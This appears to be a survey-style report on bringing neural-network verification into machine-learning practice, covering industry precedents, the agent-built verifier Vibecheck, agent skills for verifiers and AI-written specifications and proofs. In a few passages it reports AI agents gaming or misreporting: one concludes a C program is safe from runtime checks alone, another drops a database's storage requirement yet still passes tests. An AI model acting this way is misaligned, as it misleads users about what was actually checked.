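For a team with a suitable property to check, the natural place to run a verifier is at the end of the training script. The script could save the network as an ONNX file, run the verifier on a fixed set of properties with a short time limit, and print the results beside the accuracy. The person who trained the network would already be checking the accuracy, so they would see the results at much the same stage as a programmer whose change is under review. Running the verifier when someone edits the training code would be too early, because the new network would not exist yet.

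Much of the software for this already exists. VNN-COMP's organisers run verifiers from scripts, and CAISAR can pass one specification to several verifiers. MathWorks' interface to α,β-CROWN in MATLAB puts the verifier in software that engineers already use, as Facebook did by putting Infer in its review software. The fact that these products run does not show whether they increase the use of verification, and the software companies' figures cannot show it either.

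Infer's practice of showing only new problems would need some adjustment for machine learning. Suppose the verifier proved a property for 90 of 100 test inputs on the last release and for 84 on the new one. Eight inputs lost their proofs and two gained one. A list of those eight would be more useful than a list of all 16 failures. But training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. The team would first have to train the same model several times to see how much the number of proofs normally varies. If it often changes by five or six, a drop from 90 to 84 is little evidence of a real change.

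The team also has to decide what to do when the verdict is "unknown". If "unknown" blocks a release, the team could hold up a harmless network because its bounds are harder to compute, much as a slower solver could lock Amazon's customers out of their data. If "unknown" always passes, the check could become ineffective without anyone noticing. A reasonable compromise is to block releases only over properties whose failure could cause serious harm and report the rest as warnings. Using the same version of the verifier from one release to the next would at least show whether a new "unknown" comes from the network or the tool.

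Amazon's reversal of the question could help practitioners who don't know what to specify. A tool could compute what the network can do and let the practitioner judge it, rather than requiring them to write a property first. For a loan model, it might report that changing only an applicant's age can move the score by up to 40 points. The practitioner could see at once that this was unacceptable, even if they would never have thought to write the property. The Airbus Helicopters team already used bound propagation in a similar way, to find the ranges of values inside its weight estimator.

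This works only if each input means something by itself, because nobody could judge a report on how far a score can move when pixel 311 changes. Loose bounds would also cause false alarms, since the computed limit might be 40 points when no real applicant's score could move by more than ten. The tool could reduce these by also searching for actual examples and printing both the limit and the largest change it found.

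### Specialists behind the tools

The experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues most often named engineers' lack of training as a limit on adoption. Yet Facebook's programmers went from fixing almost none of the problems Infer reported to fixing over 70% without being taught separation logic, and customers of Access Analyzer don't need to know anything about solvers. In both cases, specialists did the difficult work for the users. At Amazon, specialists joined the development team, and two ranked third and fifth among contributors to the C library.

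Few machine-learning teams could hire such people themselves. A large company could have one group serve all its teams, while smaller companies would depend on the makers of their tools. A cloud provider that already trains and hosts its customers' neural networks has the weights, the computing power and a page for showing the results, so it could offer verification as an option, as Amazon does with Access Analyzer.

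The published record probably makes success look easier than it is. The people who built these tools wrote the accounts of them. Their frankness about early failures makes their figures more believable, but a company whose formal-methods project ended has less reason to write about it. All three companies also have enormous codebases or customer numbers over which to spread the cost of a specialist team.

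They also chose problems that were already causing them trouble. Facebook used records of crashes and reports from outside security researchers to decide which bugs to look for. Amazon's customers were worried about exposing private data. Better placement and clearer reports led people to act on problems they already considered important. This matches the importance that Brugger and colleagues' interviewees gave to criticality.

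## Do AI agents remove the barriers?

At Facebook and Amazon, specialists did the difficult part of formal verification so that ordinary programmers didn't have to. Few machine-learning teams can hire such specialists, but most can now use an AI agent. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz) describes an agent as a large language model in a feedback loop that can edit files, fetch web pages and run commands. A practitioner could ask an agent to install a verifier, find out why the verifier rejects a model and write the query.

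There seems to be no study of practitioners using AI agents with a neural network verifier. The evidence comes from verification researchers, from students on a formal methods course and from projects on ordinary software.

### A verifier written by an agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. The name refers to vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the model's code with little or no review (*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, 2026).

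Vibecheck came a close second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 56 more instances (35 proofs and 21 counterexamples). Vibecheck also came second in the extended track, with 574 points out of 600.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already in the literature. It uses bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed integer programming, and two established ways of describing the set of values a layer can produce. Its developers call only the part that runs branch and bound on a graphics processor "maybe new". The agent's main achievement was therefore to implement known methods well and make them work together. Bak described the development process in a July 2026 blog post.

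Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, a verifier that Bak first published several years ago. It solved less than half as many instances as Vibecheck. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's achievement, because nnenum runs only on a CPU and was entered in about half of the benchmarks.

Vibecheck shows that experts no longer need years of programming to build a competitive verifier, but not that a newcomer could build one. Bak helps to organise the competition and knew which methods were worth trying. The task also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can run its program on public benchmarks, see which instances it fails to solve and try again. Someone who needs a verifier for one unusual network would have much less feedback to give the agent.

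Practitioners already had a dozen verifiers to choose from, so one more makes little difference to them. They may gain more from using agents to modify existing tools. If an agent can write nearly a whole verifier in two months, adding support for one missing layer should be a small job. But an error in the new layer's bounds could produce false proofs, as the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA did. The agent should at least run the network on many sample inputs and check that every value stays within the computed bounds.

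### Choosing, installing and running a tool

Beyer and colleagues work on verifiers for ordinary software. Their field already had a catalogue of tools, yearly competition results and a program called FM-Weck, which downloads a tool and runs it in a container. To let an agent use these, they wrote four skills, which are text files of instructions that the agent loads when a task requires them. The skills cover looking up a tool, choosing one from the competition results, running it, and writing C or Java code in a form that verifiers accept. An agent with these skills can use more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators without manual setup.

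They tried five tasks in Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, first without the skills and then with them. They give costs for two of the tasks.

| Task | Without the skills | With the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool's maintainers and latest version | Correct, after several web searches ($0.18) | Correct, from the catalogue ($0.093) |
| Check a C program for memory errors | Correct, using checks built into the compiler | Correct, using the top-ranked verifier for this kind of program |
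| Decide whether a logical formula has a solution | Correct, by trying every combination | Correct, using a dedicated solver that also gives a certificate |
| Write a Java program and verify it | Succeeded after the user stepped in and several configurations failed | Wrote the program in a checkable form and verified it |
| Find literature on the best test generators | Partly outdated and incomplete ($0.61) | Used current competition and catalogue data ($0.45) |

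The unaided agent got four of the five tasks right, but its methods did not always justify its answers. For the C program, it looked for an installed verifier, found none, ran the compiler's checks instead and concluded that the program was safe. Those checks detect errors that occur while the program runs, so a clean run doesn't rule out errors on other inputs.

An agent could make the same substitution with a neural network. If it found no verifier on the machine, it might run an adversarial attack, fail to find a counterexample, and report that the classifier is robust. A practitioner who did not know the difference between a failed attack and a proof would think the classifier had been proven robust.

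This was a small trial with one model, and Beyer and colleagues do not claim that the skills always save money. Results also vary between models. Sonnet 4.6 answered the question about maintainers correctly without help, but in the Opus 4.7 recordings on the project's web page, SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI*, the unaided answers to that question are labelled as wrong.

Nothing similar seems to exist for neural network verifiers, but most of the parts needed to build it do. The VNN-LIB project has a database of verifiers and the features each one supports, and every competition entry comes with an installation script. In 2026, the competition's organisers published their evaluation platform, which lets anyone run the tools in containers on their own server. A researcher who knows these resources could probably write the skills in a few weeks.

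An agent with such skills should get a newcomer past many of the setup failures that König and colleagues recorded. It can export a model again with an extra dimension, read the source code behind an unexplained error, or switch to another tool. An agent that relied on competition rank would have chosen the wrong tool for König and colleagues' colour photographs, so it would do better to try several verifiers on a few pictures. The user would still need a graphics processor and, for many of the best tools, a commercial licence.

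### Writing the specification

Language models can now write most of the specifications and other annotations needed to verify short Dafny programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 110 programs, averaging about 23 lines, with all the annotations removed and only a plain-English description and some tests left alongside the code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Together they solved 108 of the programs within eight attempts, needing two on average. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved only about a third of the programs within ten attempts.

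A program can pass the verifier with a specification that differs from what the programmer wanted, so the researchers compared the generated specifications with ones that experts had written. The two were logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. In one of the exceptions, a search function was supposed to return any position where a value occurs, but the generated specification required the first position. The program happened to return the first position, so the proof succeeded. If a programmer later replaced it with a faster search that returned a different position, Dafny would reject the new code even though it was correct.

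Faria and colleagues found that tests could catch these errors. For the four programs with faulty specifications, they added tests that should be unprovable from a correct specification, such as one requiring the first position. Claude Opus 4.5 then produced a correct specification for each program.

Seven master's students also tried a version of the method built into a code editor. Each did six tasks, three with the tool and three without it, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. Students succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks with the tool and 42.1% without it, and their average times were 6.2 and 11.1 minutes, respectively.

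Seven people are too few for precise estimates. The unaided figure of 42.1% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 21. It matches 8 out of 19, so two attempts may be missing from the count. Even if both were successes, the students would have solved 10 of 21 tasks by hand, compared with 18 of 21 with the tool. The tool very probably helped these students, but they were taking a course on formal methods and already had six weeks' experience with Dafny. Their tasks, such as sorting a list, also had exact textbook definitions.

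An agent could give similar help to someone who knows what a network must do. Given the limits on a cruise control's acceleration and the code that scales its inputs, the agent could write the VNN-LIB query and convert the units. Tests would help here too. If the acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, an output of 2 should count as a failure. A query that looked for outputs below −3 "and" above 1, instead of below −3 "or" above 1, would miss this failure, so testing this one value would expose the mistake.

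For a network that recognises dogs, the agent has no exact requirement to translate. The agent can generate a local robustness query for every picture in a dataset, but someone still has to decide how large a change the classifier should tolerate and whether the answer would be useful.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proving things about software now takes far less labour. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, a landmark in the field, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as part of OSS-Verify, a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

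AI has also taken over much of this work in research mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs have confirmed Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which became public in November 2026 and is 17.4 million lines long in the proof assistant Lean. The older surveys in which experts blamed cost and lack of training for the slow spread of formal methods therefore describe obstacles that have since shrunk.

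A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files with its mathematics papers. Novaknown reports that about 38 of them did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that OSS-Verify has a similar problem because it reuses fuzz harnesses as specifications. Fuzz harnesses are small programs that developers write to feed random data into a library and see whether it crashes. Each proof shows that one harness doesn't crash on any input below 64 MB. But a harness typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof doesn't cover programs that call them in another order.

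The example is a small library that reads data in pieces. One function opens a block of data, another copies the next few bytes from it, and a third closes it. The copying function should never copy more bytes than remain in the block, but because of a bug, it compares the request with the block's total size.

The harness opens a block, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read the whole block remains, so the bug has no effect and the proof is correct. If another program opens a block of 64 bytes and asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain after the first read. The second request is still below 64, so the function accepts it and reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the block. Errors of this kind can expose private data, even though the library would have a valid proof.

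Lim and colleagues found that the existing harnesses for 29 of the OSS-Verify libraries called an average of 22.1% of the functions available to users. They had AI agents write new harnesses that can call the functions in any permitted order, which raised the average to 89.3%. They conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec*, but they write for a company that sells formal verification and so benefits if specifications remain difficult.

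The argument is right about what the existing proofs cover, but less of the difficulty may have shifted away from proving than it implies. Agents also wrote the new harnesses, and Lim and colleagues needed only light manual checks, but they have published no proofs for them and offer them to other researchers as open challenges. These proofs would be harder because a program can make any number of calls, and the prover has to describe every state the library could reach.

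People still have to judge whether a specification is the right one, which is difficult when it is long. Lim and colleagues left out two security libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness of that size. A specification for a neural network can be much shorter and still be the wrong one, as local robustness often is.

### Code and networks

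An AI agent can prove software correct by proving a fact about each function and combining the facts, because programmers divide software into functions that each have a purpose. According to Daggitt's 2025 slides, on the Topos Institute website, this doesn't work for proofs about a trained neural network in a proof assistant, because the network is huge and its parts have no meaning of their own. A neural network verifier has to compute bounds instead, and the computation takes just as long if an agent starts it.

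Proofs about code could still help close the gap between a verdict and the product. An agent might prove that the program scales its inputs correctly or reads the right sensor, but neither proof would show that a network controlling the brakes makes the right decision.

The methods in Vibecheck are mostly familiar. Agents may well find better ones, since they already produce new mathematics. But verification is NP-complete, so even an agent is unlikely to find a complete method that is fast on every network.

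For many image classifiers, the property is false, so an agent can't prove it. The agent could retrain the network until the property holds, but the team would have to watch what else changed. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is perfectly robust, so it would pass any check of robustness alone. Something like this has happened with ordinary software. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests.

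### Trusting the agent's work

An agent that runs a verifier can introduce errors, such as exporting an old version of the model, getting a limit wrong or misreporting the verdict. A careful user can check for these by asking for the model file, the query and the verifier's raw output, and then running any counterexample through the network. Reading the query takes some skill, but less than writing it.

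Practitioners also have to decide whether to trust a verifier that an agent wrote. Vibecheck received no penalties in the 2026 competition, even on SoundnessBench, which is encouraging, but the competition can miss a false proof.

A regulator would probably want more evidence. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* describes unguided vibe coding as unsuitable for aircraft, cars and other products whose safety standards require traceable evidence of correct behaviour. A company that wanted to rely on a tool like Vibecheck could produce some of this evidence after the tool is built by writing down what it must do and testing it thoroughly.

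Proof certificates would make it less important who wrote the verifier. The verifier in alabsystems' *ny* project produces them for some of its proofs, using exact fractions. A reliable checker would reject a false proof whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty verifier, but it would still accept a correct proof of the wrong property.

### Does anyone want the proof?

Agents make a proof cheaper to produce but no more valuable. A team that can justify spending £500 on a proof cannot justify a week of an engineer's time for the setup, but it can justify having an agent do the setup for a few pounds and an hour of the engineer's time. Nobody knows how many teams are in this position, and those with little to lose from a failure still have no reason to ask for a proof.

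Demand for proofs about code is likely to rise. Willison (2025) reports Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because AI-written code benefits from stronger checks and AI makes the tools easier to use. Lorica adds that proofs could make AI coding faster. These arguments apply to code, so a team whose agents write thousands of lines a day has a new reason to verify those lines but not its image classifier, which is no more dangerous than before.

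Agents could also introduce verifiers to practitioners who have never heard of them but ask an agent to check a model before release. But the agents in Beyer and colleagues' trial first looked for tools already on the machine, and improvised when they found none. On a computer with PyTorch but no verifier, an agent is likely to measure accuracy on a test set, as most practitioners do now.
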